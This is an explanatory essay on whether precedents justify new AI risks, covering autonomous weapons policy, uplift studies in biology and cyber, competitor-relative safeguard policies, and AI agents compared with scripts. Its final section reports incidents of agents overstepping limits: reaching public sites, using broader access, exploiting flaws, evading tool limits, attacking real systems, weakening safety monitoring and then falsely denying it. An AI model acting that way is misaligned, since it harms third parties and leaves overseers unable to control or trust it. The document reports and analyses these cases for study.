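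Outsiders can't tell how well any of this works. Kahn, citing a Congressional Research Service report, writes that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review as of 2019, and found no evidence by March 2023 that this had changed. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson said that September that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. Legal precedents are useful partly because later courts can read the reasons for them. If officials have approved an autonomous weapon, they have made neither the approval nor their reasons public.

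The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A decision to launch a weapon that then finds its own target can meet this requirement. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, although the popular phrase "a human in the loop" might suggest that it does.

### The order to revise the directive

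President Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update the directive. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text by early December. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also orders an annual review because AI is changing so quickly. Kahn notes that Pentagon directives otherwise last up to ten years, so yearly reviews would give officials far more chances to notice that a precedent had become outdated.

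The direction of the change is less reassuring to critics. The memorandum tells agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment and to get the most advanced AI models to national security staff without delay. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. This definition describes supervising a system more than choosing its targets. An updated directive that relied on the definition could accept a weapon even if nobody could stop it before its first mistake.

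*Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, argues for widening the definition. The directive excludes systems that are not weapons, but CSIS would count software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would close a gap. Suppose a program proposes 300 targets, an officer approves each in a few seconds, and ordinary missiles hit them. Because a person has selected every target, the missiles are semi-autonomous and the senior review has no autonomous weapon to examine, even though the software may have done nearly all the selecting. The drawback of the wider definition is that it would lengthen the list of precedents, since militaries have used computers to rank targets for decades.

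### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block an agreement.

Some governments, including the United States, Russia and India, have generally held that existing law is sufficient, at least for now. They argue from continuity that the laws of war already require commanders to spare civilians whatever weapon they use, and that these laws were adequate for guided missiles and automatic guns without a treaty for each. Russian diplomats have gone further and argued that highly automated weapons already in service should not be put in a special category that needs restricting. In a 2019 working paper, Russia defined lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned systems "other than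 ordnance" that work without any involvement of an operator. The Harpy is a munition, so this definition would exclude it, along with any weapon that has a supervisor.

Other governments, including Austria, Brazil and Pakistan, say that these weapons raise problems that existing law does not settle. That law requires commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful, but it does not specify how much they must know about a target that a machine will choose hours later. In September 2025, 42 states said in a joint statement to the expert group that its draft was a good enough basis for negotiating, according to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site.

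In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the laws of war, proposed rules for autonomous weapons, which it defines broadly enough to include existing ones. It would ban those whose effects nobody can adequately predict and those that target people. For the rest, it recommends human supervision and limits on the kinds of target, the duration, area and scale of use, and the presence of civilians. Phalanx, as navies already use it, would mostly satisfy these limits. The proposal takes the conditions that made older weapons tolerable and makes them binding on all autonomous weapons, regardless of age.

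In 2026 the expert group agreed on a definition of lethal autonomous weapons. Like the American definition, it covers weapons that can select and engage targets without an operator stepping in, but it adds that the weapons must be able to identify the target and that the attack must be capable of killing someone. The definition applies to weapons of any age. Lundgren and Wood object that it is still too broad, because a gun that fires only at missiles can kill someone if the debris lands on a house.

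The verb "identify" could again exclude older weapons. Phalanx checks the path and speed of an approaching object but never establishes what it is, and a mine reacts to pressure or noise. A government that wanted to keep them out of a treaty could argue that neither identifies anything. The treaty could then have the odd effect of restricting a careful new weapon that recognised tanks but not a crude one that fired at whatever came near. A sensible text would have to define identification to include matching a sensor reading to a target profile.

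On 21 November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, in The Science Diplomat. Experts have two years to draft a text, and the conference left open whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

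This outcome partly defeats the claim that existing rules are enough, since the governments that made the claim have agreed to work on new ones. But the text could simply restate existing law for autonomous weapons, so the governments haven't conceded that these weapons are a new kind of thing. The treatment of weapons like the Harpy will probably show which way the talks are going. A text that exempted everything already in service would write the continuity argument into a treaty and give manufacturers a strong reason to describe each new weapon as a version of an old one.

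### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute of early 2026 was about a contract, but it depended on the same words. The Pentagon wanted AI companies to allow all lawful use of their models. Anthropic refused two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the weapons because current models were not reliable enough, so its objection could expire as models improved. The company also offered to work with the Pentagon to improve reliability and said the Pentagon had not accepted.

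The Pentagon's position has a respectable precedent. Companies that sell rifles or aircraft don't choose the battles in which soldiers use them, and many people would be uneasy if they did. Elected governments make those decisions under the law, and a supplier that can veto a use has power over the military without having been given it.

Still, "lawful" is an easy standard to meet here. No treaty or American statute bans autonomous weapons as such, and the directive is Pentagon policy, which the department can rewrite or waive. A promise to use a model only lawfully would therefore allow uses that the directive currently delays for review. Suppliers also routinely state the conditions in which their products work, as when an engine maker warns against flying above a certain altitude. Anthropic's statement about reliability was partly a warning of this kind, but the company also refused to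 supply the model, so the two sides could not settle the dispute by adding a warning label.

Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, answered Anthropic by citing missile defence and drone swarms as precedents, since people are too slow to approve each shot. In an example he gave in March 2026, American forces have about 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and intercepting it automatically carries little risk because the interception happens in space. His reading of the precedents matters more than most because, under the 2023 directive, the holder of his post is one of the three officials who decide whether an autonomous weapon may enter formal development.

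The missile example is a good argument for automatic firing, but it is much less relevant to Anthropic's refusal. The company objected to weapons that take people out of the decision entirely, and it said its proposed contract terms would have allowed missile defence. The Pentagon classes a missile defence system as autonomous even if an operator can stop it, but Anthropic may not consider such a system "fully autonomous". Part of the dispute was therefore about weapons that Anthropic had already said it would allow.

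The phrase "drone swarms" can refer to defending against a swarm or attacking with one. A supervised gun or laser that shoots down drones attacking an American base is close to Phalanx, and the directive exempts it from senior review. An American swarm that searches for vehicles to destroy is much closer to LOCAAS, which the Pentagon never fielded. The missile-defence precedent supports only the defensive use.

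President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. The June memorandum then turned the Pentagon's position into general policy. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's approval. The White House also directed agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate these policies, with waivers of up to a year.

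### Whether a general-purpose model inherits the precedent

Suppose the Navy replaced the software in Phalanx, a ship's gun, with a general-purpose model and kept the gun's job the same. Some of the reasons for accepting Phalanx concern its job and would still hold. There are few civilians around a warship, sailors nearby can switch the gun off, and a person would be too slow. Other reasons concern the software, including its low rate of mistakes and engineers' ability to state in advance what it will fire at. These would have to be established again from the beginning.

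Phalanx compares a few measurements with limits that its crew can read and adjust. A large model's answer depends on billions of learned values, and a slight change in the scene can alter it in ways nobody foresaw. This difference matters more than the one people often cite, that older software is deterministic, because engineers can also make a large model return the same output every time for the same input. Testing can reduce the uncertainty about a large model's answers, but each result applies only to the version tested.

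That makes the testing expensive. By the earlier calculation, the Navy needs about 300 clean firings to be confident that the error rate is below 1 per cent. If the supplier releases four versions a year and the Navy wants that assurance in five kinds of surroundings, the Navy needs about 6,000 clean trials a year. Simulations could supply many of them if they resembled real firings closely enough.

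The directive's principles for military AI also call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses, so a model's success at writing code or summarising reports would not count towards its approval for use in a gun. A new version of the model is also a change of algorithm, which may require another senior review. This is hard to reconcile with the order to supply the most advanced models without delay. If the Pentagon puts each new release into weapons, either the reviews will delay the releases or officials will be tempted to decide that very few changes count as a substantial difference.

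An enemy would also have new ways to fool the model. The Allies beat the T5 torpedo by towing noisy steel bars. Words painted on a roof might mislead a model that can read, but they would not affect Phalanx. Expected countermeasures are one of the five respects the directive lists, so this change alone could end the old approval.

Defenders of the new software reply that older target recognition can't tell whether civilians are standing beside a target. A general-purpose model might detect a school bus next to a missile launcher, or infer from radio traffic that an approaching aircraft is an airliner in trouble. These defenders say critics compare the new model with an idealised Phalanx and overlook the real one's limits. The reply is plausible, and trials could test it by showing both systems the same scenes and counting the wrong shots.

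The precedent would apply almost unchanged if the Navy kept the old checks on path and speed and gave the model only the power to cancel a shot. Given the same settings, the gun would fire only at targets the old gun would also have fired at, so the model's mistakes could not endanger bystanders in any new way. A wrong cancellation could still endanger the ship by letting a missile through, and the model would have to decide within a few seconds. A swarm that searches for vehicles on land has no accepted set of old checks to keep, so even if its model could only cancel attacks, the weapon itself would still need to be justified.

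## Comparing new AI models with existing tools and earlier models

A few users of general-purpose AI models will want help with a crime. Developers often reply that these people could already get the same help elsewhere. Researchers have tried to make this continuity argument measurable. They call the disputed quantity marginal risk, the risk a new system adds to what is already possible without it.

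### Marginal risk and the baseline

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for assessing marginal risk. They were writing about open models, whose developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it. The developer can't recall it or see what people do with it. Critics feared that open models would help terrorists, hackers and fraudsters, and defenders replied that much of the same information was on Wikipedia. The method has six steps:

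1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Describe how much of this harm already happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law.
4. Gather evidence of what open models add.
5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Public versions of the continuity argument tend to skip to the fourth step. In the second and third steps, the analyst has to write down why people find the present situation acceptable, including the conditions their acceptance depends on.

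The answer also depends on the baseline, the situation against which the added risk is measured. Suppose a new open model can explain a dangerous chemical reaction. It adds a great deal of risk compared with having no help, but may add little compared with a web search. Compared with a closed model that refuses such questions, it adds whatever risk the refusals would have prevented. If a rival has already released a similar open model, it may add almost none. All four statements can be true of the same model, so "low marginal risk" is unclear until the speaker names the baseline. Kapoor and colleagues add that analysts shouldn't assume a closed model is a safe baseline, because people get around its safeguards too.

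They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six of them incomplete. They point out that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong. It does not, however, establish whether open models add risk.

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases and reached different conclusions. The first was software that finds security flaws automatically. They judged the marginal risk low because they knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models for this purpose, and because attackers and defenders had both used such tools for years. They stated their assumption that defenders would keep their better access to the best tools and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders.

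The second case was sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 such images of women with older techniques. But once someone has adjusted an open model to depict a particular person, people with no skill can use it to make these images, sometimes on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable. It is true that Photoshop could already make such images, but that doesn't account for the increase in the number of people who can make them.

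By their own account, the method does not weigh risks against benefits, and it covers only threats that somebody has already thought of.

### GPT-2, where the comparison held

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs. It withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. It released four sizes over nine months, from 124 million weights in February to 1.5 billion in November, while looking for signs of harm.

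*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes OpenAI's monitoring of websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, probably because of the press attention, but the discussion had died down by May, and those involved showed little understanding of machine learning. OpenAI found no direct misuse on public forums and only a few explicit plans for it. Cornell University researchers who studied how people react to the model's text reported diminishing returns from making the model larger.

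The largest GPT-2, 12 times the size of the smallest, did no more visible harm than the smaller ones. But this evidence covers only public activity. Solaiman and colleagues acknowledge that criminal groups and states are much harder to monitor, and that several governments had experimented with the model. By November, outsiders had also reproduced the largest model and one group had published its version, so withholding the original would have achieved less than in February.

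GPT-2's clean record is weak evidence about the dangers of today's models, even though they belong to the same family. People sometimes cite it as proof that developers exaggerate the dangers of new models. Solaiman and colleagues explained that GPT-2 was hard to misuse because producing convincing messages in bulk still took a lot of human supervision, and they warned that an easy-to-use interface could change that. Today's models have such interfaces and need far less supervision.

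### "No more help than web search"

Researchers have tested the comparison with web search most carefully in biology, where the fear is that a model could help someone with little training make a biological weapon.

In an early trial published in January 2024, OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet, and the other half could also use GPT-4, the company's best model at the time. Participants answered questions about creating a biological threat, and graders scored the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. The biologists with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than those without it, and the students 0.25 points higher. Neither difference was statistically significant.

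Kapoor and colleagues cited this trial, along with one from the research organisation RAND, as finding that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for an attack. They added that information might not be the main obstacle. Their reading is fair, but people repeating it can easily shorten "no significant difference" to "no difference". With about 25 people in each group, OpenAI's trial could easily have missed a modest effect, and the small differences it recorded all favoured the model.

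Sixteen months later, Anthropic made the same kind of comparison and got a different result. Before it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, the company asked small groups to write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored about 25 per cent, and those who also had the model scored about 63 per cent. Anthropic said it had not established that the model had crossed its danger threshold, but could no longer rule this out. It introduced stricter safeguards, including tighter security around the model's weights and separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

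Writing a plan is different from carrying it out in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial of practical skills, run from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety filters off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The people who judged the samples did not know which group each came from.

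Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core sequence of three tasks, against five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). On the task of growing cells, 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further on average, with more people completing 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Combining all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

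The trial is good evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one. Hong and colleagues expected about 19 per cent of the internet group to finish, and because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They warn that newer models and more practised users may do better, so the result is not a worst-case estimate.

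On computer-based tasks, AI made a much bigger difference. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with AI answered correctly more than 17 per cent of the time, compared with about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet. The paper describes the AI group as 4.16 times more accurate, which appears to be an odds ratio, since the percentages differ by a factor of about 3.4. The one exception was a test of long written answers about virology, on which the two groups scored about the same.

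As of late 2026, the claim that AI models give "no more help than web search" is false for many questions that a person can answer at a desk. In practical work, the claim was roughly true of mid-2025 models when the task was to finish the whole sequence, but those models are now more than a year old. OpenAI and Anthropic no longer rely on the claim. OpenAI has applied its stricter biological safeguards to its leading models since July 2025, and Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) to maintain or improve its May 2025 safeguards.

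Web search has also changed, because search engines now show AI summaries above their results. Hong and colleagues had to block these summaries to keep their internet group away from AI. Someone who says today that a model adds nothing to a web search may therefore be comparing one AI model with another.

### Simulated networks that no model had beaten

Earlier results can also mislead people who use them accurately. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, builds simulated computer networks and has models try to break into them. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a company network and requires 32 steps to take over. Until April 2026, people could accurately say that no model had completed all 32.

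That month Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in three attempts out of ten. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of the model then succeeded in six. The newer version also beat Cooling Tower, an imitation industrial control system that no earlier model had passed, in three attempts out of ten. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete The Last Ones, and the institute took this as a sign that the gains were not limited to one family of models.

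The institute also tested models on Zero Energy, a much harder network with no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into it. On 1 December 2026 the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken in on every completed run without human help, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models some extra access at the start, so the result does not show that they could break into a well-guarded company. But GPT-5.6 Sol's failures would have been a very poor basis for predicting what its successors could do.

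Tests of this kind can make steady progress look like a sudden jump. If a model has a 90 per cent chance of completing each of 32 steps, and failing any step ends the attempt, it completes the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. At 96 per cent per step the figure is 27 per cent, and at 99 per cent it is 72 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real attackers can retry a failed step, but a long run of failures can end soon after the model becomes a little more reliable at each step.

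Small numbers of attempts add to the problem. As with the firing records of weapons, something that never happened in a short run may still happen rarely. Recording how far each attempt got, as Hong and colleagues did with their 22 laboratory steps, is safer than counting only complete successes.

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues reasonably judged that automated flaw-finding posed low marginal risk. Their judgement relied on a stated assumption about how models would develop, so anyone citing it now needs to check whether that assumption still holds.

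### Comparing a model with its predecessor

Developers' policies offer some protection against the gradual drift seen in chains of medical devices. Anthropic promises to publish a new risk analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The new model is therefore compared with the last versions reviewed, as on a strict reading of the Pentagon's directive, though the company decides what counts as significant.

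OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's main policy on severe risks, covers incremental updates only if they bring unexpectedly large gains in capability. It also says that a model adapted from one below the "High" danger level ordinarily needs no extra safety measures unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain. This rule is sensible for a smaller, cheaper copy of an existing model. But it works only if somebody checks for gains, and it saves effort by not requiring tests of every copy.

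The two danger levels in OpenAI's framework roughly sort capabilities by whether a continuity argument can be made about them. High capabilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, while Critical ones create a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra became the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level for cybersecurity. By the company's definition, this meant that earlier systems were no longer an adequate guide to what the model could do.

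OpenAI nevertheless described Astra partly by comparing it with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It called Astra better aligned, meaning that Astra keeps to its instructions and limits more reliably. In tests with prompts designed to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden requests for cyber assistance, according to OpenAI, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through thus fell almost fivefold.

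Whether the risk also fell depends on what an attacker can achieve with each successful request. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, found that success on hard challenges involving real software and hardware rose from 17 to 39 per cent, and that neither model solved any of the most difficult ones. If the harm per successful request had grown in the same proportion, Astra would still be the safer model. On the institute's hardest network, though, the older model never succeeded and Astra always did. An attacker who wanted that kind of break-in would have gained nothing useful from the older model, despite its weaker refusals.

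Comparing a new model with its predecessor is still worthwhile because it shows whether the safeguards improved. A company that couldn't show better safeguards on a more capable model would have a serious problem. But whether the improvement is enough depends on the new model's abilities.

### Comparing a model with a rival's

A company can also argue that its model adds little risk because a competitor has already released something as dangerous. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all say in their safety policies that they take competitors' models into account. A company might weaken its safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

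Under OpenAI's clause, the company may adjust its own safeguard requirements if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the line "may adjust our requirements" in OpenAI's announcement. The announcement's next sentence listed these conditions, so the line on its own makes the policy look looser than it is.

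If every company could apply the clause accurately, it would limit a race to the bottom, because the least careful company's safeguards would set the floor for all the others. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests and a rival's stop 90 per cent. OpenAI could go down to 91 per cent, but no further unless the rival weakened its safeguards again. A rival with the same clause would have no excuse to do so, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two.

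GovAI points out that outsiders find it very hard to measure a competitor's capabilities and safeguards. Two companies might each stop 99 per cent of dangerous requests but believe that the other stops two percentage points fewer than it really does. The first thinks its rival is at 97 and moves to 98. The second then thinks the first is at 96 and moves to 97. The first then thinks the second is at 95 and moves to 96. Both end up with weaker safeguards, while each believes throughout that it is the more careful one. The duty to publish evidence for the comparison might prevent this, since the rival could object.

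### Why one company might not act alone

Anthropic used to reject this kind of comparison. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. This commitment was meant to apply regardless of what other companies did. In February 2026, Anthropic changed the policy to separate what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and said it cannot promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

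The reasoning is that society cares about the total risk from all AI systems. If one developer stops to build better safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies determine the pace of development. The developer that stopped can also no longer do safety research at the frontier or influence regulation. When a model refuses a request, an attacker can switch to a rival's model, while a legitimate security researcher loses a useful tool. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

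GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously supports the change, arguing that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that a company won't follow in practice. GovAI thinks that whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic applies it and how other companies react.

If Anthropic judges that the industry as a whole is imposing a high risk and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with competitors, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. The company also promises to admit when a model poses significant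 absolute risk, even if it adds little to the total.

Other commitments depend on competitors' progress and precautions. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their precautions. Neither commitment applies in the more likely situation, where several companies have similarly capable models and some are careless. This version of the policy took effect in July 2026 and was still current in December, according to Anthropic (2026).

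Unlike OpenAI's clause, Anthropic's policy does not generally require the company to stay more careful than the rival it cites, though it does promise to maintain at least the biological safeguards of 2025. Anthropic has to disclose more of its reasoning than OpenAI and get approval from more people. OpenAI's terms may change soon. In August 2026, after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

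The argument that attackers will switch to another model is strongest for deliberate misuse by determined people and much weaker for accidents. GovAI gives the example of a model that offers bad medical advice or assists a suicide attempt. Such harms grow with the number of users, so a company that weakens its safeguards harms its own users whatever its rivals do. Some would-be attackers are also impulsive or lazy, and won't look for another model after a refusal. A rival's model may also be withdrawn. If a government forces this, a company that lowered its safeguards in response to that model becomes the new weak point. Weights that anyone can download are a more lasting baseline because nobody can withdraw them.

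Relying on rivals also fits poorly with how both companies measure danger. OpenAI defines High biological capability as meaningful help to novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons uses a world with only the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline. Both chose a fixed year so that the industry's progress could not make each new model look harmless. If a company sets its safeguards by looking at competitors, its baseline moves with the industry, and the companies could all get steadily more dangerous while each truthfully said that it was adding little. A company that reports only what a release adds to current models leaves out how far the total danger has risen since a fixed date, which the public most needs to know.

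The claim that one company can achieve little alone can be tested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the choices of the people who build it. On the day the essay appeared, Anthropic said that it had paused the general release of new advanced models until its safety and security measures caught up (Eadicicco, 2026: *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). If attackers move to other companies' models, those companies should see a matching rise in attempted misuse during the pause. If those companies don't see one, the case for lowering safeguards to match a rival's is weaker than both policies assume.

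## Earlier automation as a precedent for AI agents and automated AI research

Defenders of AI also argue that AI agents working without approval only extend the scripts, autopilots and scheduled jobs that companies have run unattended for decades, and that using AI for AI research continues what compilers and chip-design software began. An AI agent here is a general-purpose model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files or fill in web forms as well as write text.

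### Scripts, autopilots and scheduled jobs

A script is a short program that carries out a fixed series of commands. Administrators schedule scripts to copy files, delete old records and restart servers at night, often with an administrator's full powers, and nobody approves each deletion. An autopilot can hold an airliner's course for hours and in some conditions land it. Similarly, a person starts an AI agent, it takes many steps by itself, and the person sees the result afterwards.

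Scripts have also done great damage. In August 2012, faulty trading software cost Knight Capital, an American brokerage, more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. A defender of agent autonomy can fairly ask why agents should need approval for every step when automation that can cause such losses does not.

People tolerate scripts largely because someone can read them beforehand. A backup script might contain one command that copies a folder to a particular drive. If the drive is full, the command fails and the script stops or records an error. An agent told to back up the folder has to choose its own commands, and if one fails, it may try another.

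Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in which an upload to an internal drive failed and Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, until an automatic check stopped it. A script would have tried the public site only if somebody had written that site into it. In another case, somebody asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it tried to use a role with full control of the account.

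Agents can also act on more systems. An autopilot moves the controls of one aircraft, while an agent with a browser can act on any website that accepts its requests. The best-known early program to move freely between strangers' computers is a poor precedent for this wider access. In 1988 Robert Morris, a Cornell student, released a program that spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of machines, and a court convicted him under the US computer fraud law.

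An owner can make an agent more like a script by letting it run only, say, 20 listed commands inside a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Such an agent meets most of the conditions on which people accept scripts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because somebody has to configure each new capability. Writing a script takes the same kind of effort, which many people use agents to avoid.

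### When people approve almost everything

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask for permission before running most commands. Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which a separate program called a classifier reviews each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment.

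Anthropic reported that users had approved 97 per cent of the permission requests, and suggested that many were clicking without reading. The high approval rate doesn't show that automatic approval changes little, because if one request in a thousand were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would still approve 99.9 per cent of them. The share of dangerous requests that users refuse matters more than the overall approval rate.

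Anthropic compared 1,053 paid testers with a classifier that blocks dangerous commands. Partway through each session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 143 times (13.6 per cent), while the classifier blocked the same commands 937 times (89 per cent). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

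Anthropic has an interest in the result, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects. But neither point easily explains such a large gap. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude presented for approval, which suggests that people exercise judgement when a proposal gives them something to think about.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and those working on delicate systems may have been more likely to keep manual approval.

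On this evidence, the classifier is a much better check than a tired person, so "it changes little" understates its effect. That phrase is also based on the assumption that the agent will keep doing the same amount of work. Anthropic reports that business users in auto mode submit about 25 per cent more code changes, and the robotics company Nuro leaves research agents running overnight. On the testers' figures, manual review misses about 86 per cent of dangerous commands and the classifier about 11 per cent. Agents could therefore take almost eight times as many actions before the same number of dangerous commands got through, if dangerous commands stayed equally common.

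Someone clicking through permission requests is at least present, like the operator of a human-supervised weapon, and can stop a session that has gone wrong. Auto mode restores some of this oversight by returning to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A quarter of interactive sessions had been starting with all permission requests switched off, and for those users auto mode adds a check.

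A single classifier also gives attackers one target to study. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks designed to get past it. Anthropic then strengthened it, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

### The cases of October 2026

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past the limits of its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Fortune reported that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police site.

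Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. A programmer could choose to write a script that does any of these things, but here nobody had chosen them.

Two weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined more serious behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute had asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. The testers had switched off its cyber safeguards and deliberately left the internet connected, so the result does not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

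That month, according to ABC News, OpenAI reported two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this might be "benign" persistence but had no satisfying explanation. This is a serious problem for automatic approval, because a check is useful only if the agent cannot alter it.

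A sceptic can accept all this and still call agents tools. In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, Moody (2026) objects that the popular word "rogue" treats software as a person and hides other problems. Some of the evidence supports this. In September, Anthropic reviewed earlier security incidents and found that its models had kept trying to solve the exercises throughout and had not tried to hide what they did. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Mythos 5 still attacked. An agent that attacks a stranger's computer to complete its assigned task may have no intentions of its own, but it still does not meet the conditions under which people accept scripts.

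### Compilers and chip-design software

In the early 1950s, programmers wrote machine instructions almost one by one. Compilers, which translate a more readable language into machine instructions, took over that work. IBM's Fortran compiler of 1957 cut the number of statements a programmer had to write by a factor of about 20, and programmers later used compilers to write better compilers. Chip engineers once drew circuits by hand, but software now arranges billions of transistors and runs on chips that earlier versions of the software helped design.

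People have used computing tools to build better ones for 70 years without the process running out of control. Defenders of automated AI research see no reason to expect anything different when an AI model writes code for its successor.

The process stayed manageable because each tool sped up some steps and left the rest to people. Suppose a tool makes a fraction *f* of the work *s* times faster, while the remaining steps take as long as before. The whole job then speeds up by

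1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

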